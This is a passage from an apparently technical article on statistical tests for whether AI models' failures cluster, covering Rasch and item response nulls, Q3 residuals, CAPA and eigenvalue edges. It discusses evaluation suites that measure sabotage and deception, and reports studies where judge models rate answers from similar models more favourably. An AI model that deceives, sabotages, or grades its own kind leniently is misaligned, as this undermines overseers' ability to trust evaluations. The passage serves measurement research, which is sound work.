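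According to Chen and Small's *Exact Tests for the Rasch Model via Sequential Importance Sampling* (2005), Georg Rasch, who introduced the model, proposed this kind of test but never carried it out because the probability was too complicated to calculate. Even a 12-by-12 table in which every row and column total is 2 has about 22 quadrillion arrangements, according to the lecture slides *Testing the Rasch Model*. In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Rasch Model* (2001), Ponocny approximated the p-value by randomly changing the table while preserving its totals, much as ecologists do. Chen and Small offered a faster sampling method, and Norman Verhelst published another in 2008.

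The free R package eRm uses Verhelst's sampler. For each pair of behaviours, its basic test counts the AI models with the same result on both. With N models and an overlap of S, this count is N − cᵢ − cⱼ + 2S. Since the totals cᵢ and cⱼ are fixed, the test gives the same p-value as one based on the overlap. The package draws 500 tables by default, according to its documentation page *NPtest function*. That is too few to resolve the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011 for 45 pairs, so an evaluator would need to draw more.

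### Why the slope matters

Suppose half of the AI models have a level of −1 and half have a level of +1, and every behaviour has a difficulty of 0. Each behaviour then appears in half of the models on average. The only link between any two behaviours is the shared level, but the strength of that link depends on their slopes:

| Pair of behaviours | Share of models with both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
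| Unrelated to the level | 25.0% | 0 |
| Both with slope 1 | 30.3% | 0.21 |
| One with slope 1, one with slope 2 | 33.8% | 0.35 |
| Both with slope 2 | 39.5% | 0.58 |

When two behaviours both have slope 1, 73% of high-level models and 27% of low-level models show each one, so the share of all models that show both is (0.73² + 0.27²)/2, or about 30%. With slope 2, the percentages are 88% and 12%, and the share rises to about 39%.

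A Rasch null would report the last pair as clustered. Suppose a suite has ten such behaviours, eight with slope 1 and two with slope 2, and all ten have the same column total. A fixed-totals shuffle then gives every pair the same expected overlap, the average over all 45 pairs, which is about 31.8% of models and equivalent to a correlation of 0.27. The correlation between the two slope-2 behaviours is 0.58. With 20 models, they would co-occur in about 7.9 models instead of the expected 6.4, a difference the test could easily miss. With 200 models, they would co-occur in about 79 instead of 64, and the test would almost always report a link.

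The equal-likelihood argument fails because the exponent now contains the slopes. Suppose one model is at level +1 and another is at −1, and each shows a different one of two behaviours, with slopes 2 and 1. The model at +1 is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to show the steeper behaviour as the shallower one, but a fixed-totals shuffle gives both arrangements equal probability.

Each behaviour in a steep pair correlates at 0.35 with the other eight behaviours, whereas ordinary behaviours correlate with each other at 0.21. If two slope-1 behaviours had a specific link, they could correlate at 0.58 with each other but still at only 0.21 with the rest. The two-parameter version uses this difference to separate slope from link. In a table of 20 models, however, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.2, larger than the 0.14 gap between 0.35 and 0.21.

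### Fitting, checking and simulating

The two- and three-parameter versions have no exact shuffle, so the analyst has to estimate their parameters and simulate tables:

1. Fit the chosen version to the evaluation table.
2. Simulate tables from the fit and check that overall levels vary as much in them as in the real table.
3. For each pair of behaviours, compute the correlation that remains after subtracting the fitted probabilities.
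4. Refit the same version to each simulated table and compute the same correlations.
5. Compare the real correlations with the simulated ones.

The second step checks that the null reproduces the general tendency. If the simulated models are too similar to one another, ordinary differences in overall level among the real models will look like clustering. The simplest check is to compare the variance of the row totals in the real and simulated tables.

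Some fitting methods fail this check because they count chance variation twice, which is avoidable. Suppose every AI model has a 50% chance of showing each of ten behaviours. The row totals then vary only by chance, with a variance of 2.5. An analyst who estimates a separate level for each model will mistake this variation for real differences, and simulating from those levels adds chance variation again. The simulated row totals have an average variance of 4.75, almost twice the real one. It is better to estimate how widely the levels vary, usually by assuming a normal distribution, and to draw new levels from that distribution in each simulation.

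Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, ran a check of this kind on 24 language models and 500 multiple-choice questions, so the columns are questions instead of behaviours. Ali measured spread by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which grows as more of the variation falls along one dimension. A null passed if the real value lay between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its simulations.

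| Scoring rule | Rasch | Two-parameter | Three-parameter, floor of 25% | Fixed-totals shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original order of options | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Right in all four orders of options | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The pattern for the three item response models makes sense given how often lucky guesses occur under each rule. They are common under the first rule, so a null needs a floor on the probability of a correct answer, but rare under the second, where an AI model would have to guess correctly four times. An evaluator who chose the null before thinking about guessing could easily have picked one that failed.

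A null can pass the check and still be wrong. When Ali simulated tables from a two-parameter model, the Rasch null passed every time despite having the wrong slopes. The correct type of null can also fail. When Ali simulated tables from a Rasch model, the refitted Rasch null passed for only 23% of them. Part of the reason may be that Ali estimated a separate skill for each model, which can count luck twice, once in the estimated skills and again in the tables simulated from them.

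### Residual correlations

The usual statistic for the third step is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. For each AI model and behaviour, the residual is the observed result minus the fitted probability:

dₘᵢ = xₘᵢ − pₘᵢ

Q3 for a pair of behaviours is the ordinary correlation between their residuals across the AI models. It gives more weight to unlikely co-occurrences than a simple count does. If a model shows two behaviours that each had a 73% chance of appearing, the residuals are both 0.27 and their product is 0.07. If each had only a 27% chance, the residuals are both 0.73 and their product is 0.53.

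Q3 is slightly negative on average when there is no clustering. Fitting the Rasch model by maximum likelihood sets each AI model's level so that its expected row total equals its observed total. Each AI model's residuals therefore add up to zero, so a positive residual on one behaviour must be offset by negative residuals on others. If n residuals with equal variances always add up to zero, their average correlation must be −1/(n − 1). *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes the same approximation from Yen.

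The expected value is −0.11 for ten behaviours and −0.03 for Petrova and Burden's 37. Ali computed residual correlations between pairs of models instead of pairs of questions and found an average of −0.04 for 24 models, close to the formula's −1/23. With only two behaviours the value is −1 whatever the data, which also shows why the fixed-totals test needs at least three.

Researchers often treat a Q3 above 0.2 as evidence of a link between two questions. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 in published work, with little justification for any of them. In the chiropractic survey, values reached 0.26, and the researchers still concluded that its questions were independent given the level.

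Christensen and colleagues simulated Rasch data with no links between questions, using 10 to 20 questions and 200 to 1,000 respondents. The largest Q3 produced by chance fell as the number of respondents grew and rose with the number of questions, so no single cut-off worked everywhere. They recommend simulating the cut-off for each dataset, and suggest subtracting the average Q3 from the largest one, which removes most of the negative bias and makes the cut-off more stable. With 20 AI models and ten behaviours, a fixed cut-off of 0.2 would flag roughly four of the 45 pairs of behaviours by chance.

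A high Q3 can arise in several ways. One answer may logically depend on another, as in Christensen and colleagues' example of a mobility questionnaire, where anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one. Breaking into a network and scanning it first may be related in the same way. Two tests may also be nearly the same test in different words, or a group of tests may share a second dimension, such as willingness to deceive. Only a shared second dimension is the kind of clustering that would worry a safety team, and Q3 can't distinguish it from the other causes.

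### When the level absorbs the cluster

A fitted level, like a fixed row total, is calculated from the behaviours under test, so it can account for some of the clustering the test is meant to detect.

Suppose that AI models don't differ in overall level, every behaviour appears in half of them, and some behaviours are linked to one another with equal strength. Under a fixed-totals shuffle, the expected overlap for every pair of behaviours is the average overlap across all pairs. That average includes the extra overlap from the linked pairs, so the test understates the strength of each link by a fraction equal to the share of all pairs that are linked.

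| Behaviours in the suite | Linked behaviours | Linked pairs | Share of each link absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 of 45 | 2% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 of 45 | 22% |
| 10 | 8 | 28 of 45 | 62% |
| 10 | 10 | 45 of 45 | 100% |

If only one pair of tests in a broad suite is linked, fitting the null model removes almost none of the association between them. But if every test in the suite is a symptom of one tendency to deceive, the model's overall level will absorb that tendency, leaving no clustering to detect.

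The two-parameter version can explain even more, and a rich enough null can explain any pattern. In the row with five linked behaviours, the two-parameter version could give those five steep slopes and the other five flat ones, so that the "level" became whatever the five have in common. This flexibility prevents false alarms about pairs of behaviours with steep slopes, but it also hides real clusters, especially when the suite has no stronger common factor.

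In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) produced this effect deliberately, with the roles of rows and columns reversed. They trained 57 simple models, 40 of them random forests, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they fitted an item response model to the random forests alone, the forests' errors looked almost unrelated because the fitted difficulties had absorbed their shared mistakes. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added other types of model, since cases that were hard only for random forests no longer looked hard in general. Similarly, a suite needs tests from outside the suspected cluster for the level to measure anything more general than that cluster.

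### Leaving the pair out or using an outside index

The obvious remedy is to estimate each AI model's level without the two behaviours under test. An analyst could group models by how many of the other behaviours they show, then look for an association within each group. If the two behaviours may belong to a larger cluster, the count should exclude every suspected member. For example, excluding only sabotage and deception does little good if the count still includes three closely related tests of dishonesty.

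The drawback is that a level estimated from fewer behaviours is noisier, so part of the confounding survives. Return to the example in which half of the models are at −1 and half at +1, and suppose that the behaviours outside the tested pair all have slope 1. With no link beyond the shared level, the correlations within groups would be:

| What the analyst holds fixed | Both tested behaviours with slope 1 | Both tested behaviours with slope 2 |
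|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Number of 8 other behaviours shown | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Number of 20 other behaviours shown | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The true level | 0 | 0 |

With eight other behaviours, leaving out the tested pair works well for behaviours with ordinary slopes but leaves a spurious correlation of 0.25 between two with steep slopes. Leaving the pair out therefore tends to create false links, while including it tends to hide real ones.

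An outside index, such as a score from unrelated benchmarks, can't absorb the cluster either, and may be less noisy. In this example, the number of other behaviours shown has a correlation of 0.83 with the true level when there are eight other behaviours, and 0.92 when there are 20. An outside index is the better choice only if its correlation with the true level is at least as high. That is plausible for dangerous capabilities, which depend heavily on general skill, but much less plausible for failures. In PropensityBench, for example, the models' harmful choices were almost uncorrelated with their LMArena ratings, so those ratings would be a poor measure of a general tendency to misbehave. For failures, the count of other failures is probably the best measure available, and an analyst can use regression to adjust for both it and a capability index.

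### What 10 to 30 models can support

An analyst can estimate a behaviour's slope and difficulty more precisely with more AI models. Suppose, as before, that half the models are at level −1 and half at +1, and, unrealistically, that the analyst knows each model's level. The standard error of a slope of 1 is then 0.71 with 10 models, 0.50 with 20 and 0.41 with 30. With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 2, so the data can't distinguish a behaviour unrelated to the level from one strongly related to it. The estimates are even less precise when the analyst also has to estimate the levels.

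The precision of a model's level depends instead on the number of behaviours. For a model at level 1 and behaviours with slope 1 and difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.71 with ten behaviours, 0.37 with 37 and 0.10 with 500. A few dozen models can therefore support a more complex null when each has answered hundreds of questions. Ali's two-parameter fit estimated each model's skill individually but treated the questions' slopes and difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so no slope was estimated from 24 answers alone. Ali also set the floor at 25% instead of estimating it, which is sensible because few tables contain enough models at very low levels to locate it.

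Even then, the test reliably detected only large effects. Ali simulated a second skill that affected 125 of 391 questions. The test found this skill in over 90% of simulations when it was as strong as the first, but in only about a fifth when it was half as strong. With no second skill, the test with the two-parameter null gave false alarms in 6.7% or 8.7% of simulations rather than the intended 5%, depending on which model had generated the data. A cluster of two or three behaviours in a table with ten columns would be far harder to find.

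Small tables also contain models at the extremes. In the invented table, model A shows every failure and model F shows none, so maximum likelihood would put their levels at plus and minus infinity. Assuming that levels are normally distributed keeps the estimates finite, but the estimates for these models then depend heavily on that assumption. The fixed-totals shuffle avoids the problem because it never changes these rows.

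For a table with 10 to 30 models and at most a few dozen behaviours, the Rasch model is therefore usually the only item response null worth testing in full, using the fixed-totals shuffle. *Testing the Local Independence Assumption of the Rasch Model* (Debelak and Koller, 2020) combined that shuffle with Q3. In simulations, the combined test kept false positives at the intended rate and had more power than several alternatives. The test is included in eRm. It still assumes equal slopes, so an evaluator who finds a significant pair should check whether both behaviours also correlate unusually strongly with the rest of the suite. If they do, steep slopes may explain the result.

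Jo and colleagues advise analysts to use theory rather than the data to decide what the null may explain, and then to compare the results under every null they consider reasonable. For the sabotage and deception pair, an evaluator might run both the fixed-totals test and a test that adjusts for the number of other failures. If only the adjusted test finds a link, the cause could be an imperfectly measured level. If only the fixed-totals test finds one, steep slopes may explain the overlap, or the other failures may belong to the same cluster as the pair.

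## Whether different models fail on the same questions

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another's work, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. To test whether they do, an analyst can transpose the evaluation table so that each row is a question and each column is a model, with a 1 marking a correct answer. The same tests apply, but a row total now measures how easy a question is. Researchers disagree about whether a null model should allow for differences in difficulty, and their choice can determine whether models appear to share weaknesses.

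### Independent models and unequal questions

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their results match on 68% of questions.

Now suppose each model has a 98% chance of success on half of the questions and a 62% chance on the other half. Each still averages 80%, and the two models' results on any given question are independent.

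| | Both right | Both wrong | Agree on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 96.0% | 0.04% | 96.1% |
| Harder half | 38.4% | 14.4% | 52.9% |
| All questions | 67.2% | 7.2% | 74.5% |
| Expected from accuracy alone | 64% | 4% | 68% |

In a suite of 1,000 such questions, both models would miss about 72, compared with the 40 expected under a column shuffle. Shared question difficulty alone produces this gap of more than six standard deviations. When two models have the same chance as each other of answering each question correctly, unequal difficulty raises their agreement by twice the variance of those chances. Here the chances are 0.18 above or below the average, so agreement rises by 2 × 0.18² ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

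### Agreement on the same wrong answer

One way to limit the influence of difficulty is to look only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this, measuring how often the two models chose the same wrong option. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

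| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, usually 10 |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Average agreement observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than random choice predicts | 97.5% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture, which they could check only on Hugging Face, added 7.6. More accurate pairs also agreed more. For two HELM models from different developers, the regression predicts 52% agreement if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions,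 the more accurate pairs again had more strongly correlated errors.

Random choice among the wrong options is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracted 75% of mistaken answers and the other two split the rest evenly, independent models would give the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both missed, which is almost exactly the HELM average.

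Errors in the answer key could also explain why more accurate models agree more often when both are marked wrong. Suppose the key marks the wrong option as correct on 5% of four-option questions, and that models otherwise choose wrong answers at random. Two independent models that each find the true answer 60% of the time would agree on 37% of the questions that both apparently missed. Two that each find it 95% of the time would agree on 91%, because most of their apparent errors would be true answers that the key marks wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which some wrong answers may be closer to correct and better models may therefore choose them more often.

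### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use correct answers as well as wrong ones. They start from error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). An error consistency of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models with those accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. In the example with unequal questions, error consistency is (0.745 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.20. It equals phi when the two models have equal accuracy, as they do here.

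Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if they never give the same answer. It also ignores how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues address both problems with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

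Here p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives to option o, and the sum runs over all the options. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models would match. Each model's average probability on the correct option is p̄, and c_exp is calculated as if the model spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. For two models with p̄ = 0.8 on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653.

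Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two benchmarks from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, so their mistakes were more alike than accuracy alone would predict.

They also found that similarity affects how models grade one another. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. A judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA, and the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

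CAPA uses one average probability per model, so its estimate of chance agreement treats all questions as equally hard. If the two models in the earlier example always committed to one of four options and picked their wrong answers at random, their CAPA would be 0.12, even though they are independent on every question. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was "not a significant confounder" for the rise in similarity with accuracy. Their finding doesn't show how much of the similarity at a given accuracy comes from mixing easy and hard questions.

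### Forecasts of the same events

Raw correlations between errors can mislead even more when models predict events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise.

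Much of that correlation could arise because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each forecaster's guesses is 1/12, so their errors correlate at (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. This is almost as high as the correlation among the three models' errors, even though the forecasters share no information.

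Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison works only if those figures come from similar yes-or-no questions. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. For the random forecasters, both correlations would be zero. The models' forecasts might still correlate strongly within each group, but the correlation of 0.77 isn't enough to show that.

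### Adding difficulty to the null

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo and colleagues use "monoculture" to mean that models agree more than they should. They reanalysed slightly different versions of the two leaderboards, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. They compared the earlier baselines with item response models, which estimate each AI model's ability, then measured the correlation between residuals for each pair of AI models.

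To match the earlier studies, they treated every answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A model succeeds on a wrong option by not choosing it. A tempting wrong answer is therefore a difficult item, so the null can account for tempting answers as well as hard questions.

| Null model | What it treats as expected | Remaining correlation between models |
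|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Random choice among wrong options | Mostly positive |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement due to accuracy | Mostly positive |
| Item response model without difficulty | Agreement due to ability | Slightly higher than with the first two |
| Item response model with difficulty | Agreement due to ability and difficulty | Much smaller, with some pairs slightly negative |

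The last two nulls differ mainly in whether items can vary in difficulty, so difficulty accounts for most of the drop. Jo and colleagues got a similar result when they used one row per question.

As with Q3, the average correlation would be slightly negative even if no models were linked. For 72 models, it would be about −1/71, or −0.014, so the small negative correlations are not evidence that models avoid each other's mistakes.

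### The null ladder

If adding difficulty can remove most of the excess, adding more features might remove the rest. Jo and colleagues formalise this with a null ladder, a sequence of null models in which each can produce every distribution that the previous one can, and usually more. An analyst might begin with ability alone, add difficulty, then let each model have two abilities, three, and so on. At step K, the excess is the distance from the observed distribution P to the closest distribution Q that the null can produce:

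E(K) = min D(P, Q), over all Q in null K

The excess cannot rise from one step to the next, because the best fit from each step is still available at the next. Jo and colleagues also prove that a rich enough null can explain any pattern. Their proof uses a separate type of question for every possible combination of right and wrong answers.

With two models, there are four types of question: both right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right. Suppose two models with 80% accuracy always succeed and fail together because one is a copy of the other. Under the null, 80% of the questions are "both right" and 20% are "both wrong". Results never vary within a type, so the models are independent once the type is known. This null fits the data perfectly even though it doesn't include copying. With m models, it may need up to 2^m types, which is 16 for four models and about 4.7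 × 10²¹ for 72.

Another theorem extends this to residual correlations. If the nulls on a ladder come arbitrarily close to the observed distribution, the average product of two models' residuals approaches zero. The average product always lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value under the null is zero. Its expected value under the observed distribution therefore differs from zero by at most twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. That distance approaches zero as the null approaches the observed distribution.

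Jo and colleagues saw the same decline in the leaderboard data when they increased the number of abilities per model from 1 to 64. On HELM, the null with the most abilities had almost as many as there were models. A near-zero correlation under such a null is little evidence either way on whether the models share blind spots.

### Difficulty depends on the sample of models

The item response model estimates difficulty from the models in the sample, so changing the sample changes which questions count as hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null to HELM's OpenAI models alone, those models looked almost unrelated. Correlations between them appeared as the researchers added models from other developers, much as happened with the random forests in the income experiment.

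A simpler null shows how this happens. Let the expected success rate on each question be the share of models that answered it correctly. Suppose the sample contains only five models, all from one developer, which give identical answers and get 80% of them right. The expected success rate on every question is then either 100% or 0%, so the null predicts every result exactly and the test finds no excess agreement.

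Now add five unrelated models, each of which also has an 80% chance of success on every question:

| | Questions the first five get right | Questions the first five get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, first five models only | 100% | 0% |
| Average success rate, all ten models | 90% | 40% |
| Average residual for each of the first five, using all ten models | +0.1 | −0.4 |

On each question, the first five models have the same residual, so the correlation between any two of them is now 1, even though their answers haven't changed.

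Jo and colleagues prove a related result about how precisely the data determine the null's hidden quantities, such as abilities and difficulties. They define heterogeneity, h, as the variation among models or questions in whichever hidden dimension has the least. If a set of hidden values is close to the fitted set, and its predictions differ from the fitted predictions by a total of at most ε, then it lies within C × ε / √h of a set that gives exactly the fitted predictions, where C is a constant. Quadrupling h halves this limit. When models are nearly identical, very different abilities and difficulties can fit almost equally well.

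The theorem covers the stability of the estimates, but it doesn't show that the null is right. A more varied sample of models can also mislead. Take the two independent models that each get 98% of one kind of question right and 62% of the other, and add a large number of simulated models that get 80% of both kinds right. The average success rate moves towards 80% on every question, and the spurious correlation of 0.20 returns. In the last step of their income experiment, Jo and colleagues added 25 simulated models like these, each with the same chance of success on every case, so some of the correlation that appeared at that step may have come from differences in difficulty between cases.

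### Two readings of shared difficulty

The drop in correlation on HELM has two plausible explanations. The first is that question difficulty legitimately accounts for shared failures, and earlier studies exaggerated the problem. Some questions require rare knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and others are ambiguous. Students working independently would also tend to miss these questions, and their shared errors wouldn't be taken as evidence of copying.

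On the other reading, a question may be hard for today's language models because of something they share. If a popular web page contains a false claim, every model trained on it may repeat the mistake. The item response model would then estimate that the question is difficult and not count the shared mistake as excess agreement, even though a person with a textbook might find the question easy. The more widely models share a flaw, the more of the resulting agreement this method attributes to difficulty.

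In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. Random rankings would leave 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants without an interview, but the language models left about 20%. Shared errors could explain the difference, but so could some applicants being poorly qualified. Twenty perfect judges would all choose the same quarter and leave 75% without an interview. Random rankings ignore differences between applicants, just as the accuracy-only null ignores differences between questions.

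Jo and colleagues looked for further evidence by estimating two abilities for each model instead of one. On HELM, the two abilities lay almost on a single line that followed overall accuracy. A null with one ability may therefore describe these models well, or the models may be too similar for a second ability to show. The researchers favour neither explanation. They suggest that HELM may lack variety because it contains only closed models, but they mention open models when describing the data.

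On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that were not explained by accuracy or by differences in performance by type of question. The clusters seemed to match the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues argue that the null should not account for a dimension of this kind, because common origins are part of what they mean by monoculture. They conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face. This conclusion depends on a judgement about what the null may explain, as their theory implies it must.

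Jo and colleagues advise analysts to choose nulls based on theory, compare their results, and use a varied set of models and questions. If the nulls give different results, analysts should look for an interpretable reason, such as clusters of models from the same developer.

The decision that the test will inform can also narrow the choice of null hypothesis. Suppose an evaluator has tested the two models from the 98% and 62% example and wants to use one to check the other.

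| What the evaluator wants to know | What the null should explain | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How often will both miss the same question? | Nothing, because the observed rate is the answer | 7.2% |
| Do the two share flaws beyond what makes questions hard for language models in general? | Accuracy and difficulty for language models | No |
| Would a person miss fewer of the same questions? | Accuracy and difficulty for people | Unknown without human results |

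Whichever reading is correct, the evaluator would underestimate the rate of shared failure by almost half if they assumed that the models fail independently. But if the questions are hard for all language models, replacing a model with another developer's model of similar ability won't help much, whereas a human reviewer might. Human success rates on the same questions would help to distinguish the two readings, because they don't depend on which language models are in the sample.

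### A baseline that leaves out the tested pair

A study from September 2026 estimates part of the null from models outside the pair under test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they took every pairing of answers in which at least one model was wrong, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this share with:

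expected share = [pᵢ × pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢ × pⱼ)] × h̄

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates. The part in square brackets is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. For each question, Tieman and Markou calculated the chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models matched, then averaged over questions to get h̄. If most models pick the same wrong answer, h̄ rises, so this baseline is much more realistic than one that assumes models choose randomly among wrong answers.

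Their baseline allows for how attractive each wrong answer is, but it still doesn't account for errors concentrating on hard questions. If two models each have an error rate of 20%, the value in the square brackets is 0.04/0.36, or 11%. But if both have success rates of 98% on one half of the test and 62% on the other, the true figure for independent models is 0.072/0.328, or 22%. The other 36 models may also share the pair's flaws, in which case a common mistake would count as expected under h̄.

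Tieman and Markou wanted to know whether a model's ordinary writing could predict which pairs fail together. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much two models' responses had in common by compressing them. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

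Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 780 bytes together. The distance is (780 − 400)/500 = 0.76. If the second response repeated much of the first, the two would compress to fewer bytes together and the distance would be lower.

Two texts can also seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times, which kept the frequencies but destroyed the order. They then used regression to subtract the part of the distance that was predictable from the shuffled texts. They call the remainder a measure of generative-process diversity, meaning differences between the processes that could have produced the responses.

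Pairs with greater diversity on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average partial rank correlation, adjusted for capability and for differences in meaning between the responses, was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. This consistency is encouraging, especially as diversity was measured without using the benchmark answers. But a partial correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. The interval was also calculated as if the ten benchmarks were independent, although the same 38 models were tested on all of them. When Tieman and Markou resampled models within each benchmark instead, the interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks.

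The result also depends heavily on what the analyst subtracts:

| Measure of difference between responses | Average correlation with shared failure, adjusted for capability |
|---|---|
| Compression distance | +0.101 |
| Compression distance after shuffling the bytes | +0.150 |
| Compression distance minus the part that shuffling predicts | −0.148 |

Without the byte shuffle, an analyst would have concluded that pairs with more distinct writing fail together slightly more often. The result also depends on how the analyst adjusts for capability. Tieman and Markou report −0.143 using ranks, −0.110 using a quadratic curve, and only −0.026 using a straight line. They argue that the relationship between capability and shared failure is curved, which favours the first two methods. But all three methods used the same models and answers, and an analyst who had chosen the straight line in advance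 would have found almost no link.

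## Testing for groups of behaviours

Pairwise tests can miss a pattern made up of many weak correlations. Suppose every pair of 37 behaviours correlates at 0.2 across 24 models. The standard error of one correlation is about 0.21, so most pairs would not be statistically significant, and few if any would remain significant after correcting for 666 tests. A test that uses the whole correlation matrix can detect the pattern because it pools the evidence from all the pairs.

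### Eigenvalues and principal components

The first principal component is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across models, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of behaviours.

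| Correlations among sabotage, deception and privacy leaks | Eigenvalues | Weights in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1, 1, 1 | Arbitrary |
| All 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| 0.8 between sabotage and deception, otherwise zero | 1.8, 1, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 |

In the second row, each weight is 1/√3, so the variance of the sum is (3 + 6 × 0.5)/3 = 2. The first component captures 67% of the variance in that row and 60% in the third. These shares are similar, but only the second row has a general factor. An analyst should report the weights, often called loadings, alongside the share of variance, because the weights distinguish the two cases.

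If every pair of n behaviours has the same positive correlation r, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (n − 1)r. For 37 behaviours with r = 0.2, it is 8.2.

### The Marchenko–Pastur edge

Unrelated behaviours would all have eigenvalues of 1 if evaluators could test unlimited models. In a real table, chance correlations push some eigenvalues up and others down. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that the eigenvalues of a large table of independent results fill a range with a predictable upper edge:

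λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²

Here γ is the number of behaviours divided by the number of models. For 37 behaviours and 24 models, γ is 1.54 and the edge is (1 + 1.24)², or about 5.0.

| Behaviours | Models | Edge | Edge as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 33 | 13 | 6.7 | 20% |
| 37 | 24 | 5.0 | 14% |
| 37 | 240 | 1.9 | 5% |

With ten behaviours and 20 models, a first component that captures a quarter of the variance is therefore no evidence of a general factor. Petrova and Burden's main dimension captures 60.2% of the variance across 37 behaviours. If they calculated that share from correlations, the eigenvalue is about 22, far above the edge.

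Small groups are much harder to detect. In large tables, a group stands out from noise only if its underlying eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √γ, which is 2.24 for 37 behaviours and 24 models. Two behaviours that always occur together, and are unrelated to everything else, have an underlying eigenvalue of 2, which is below this threshold. If the behaviours in a group had correlations of 0.5 with each other, the group would need at least four of them to exceed the threshold.

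### Parallel analysis

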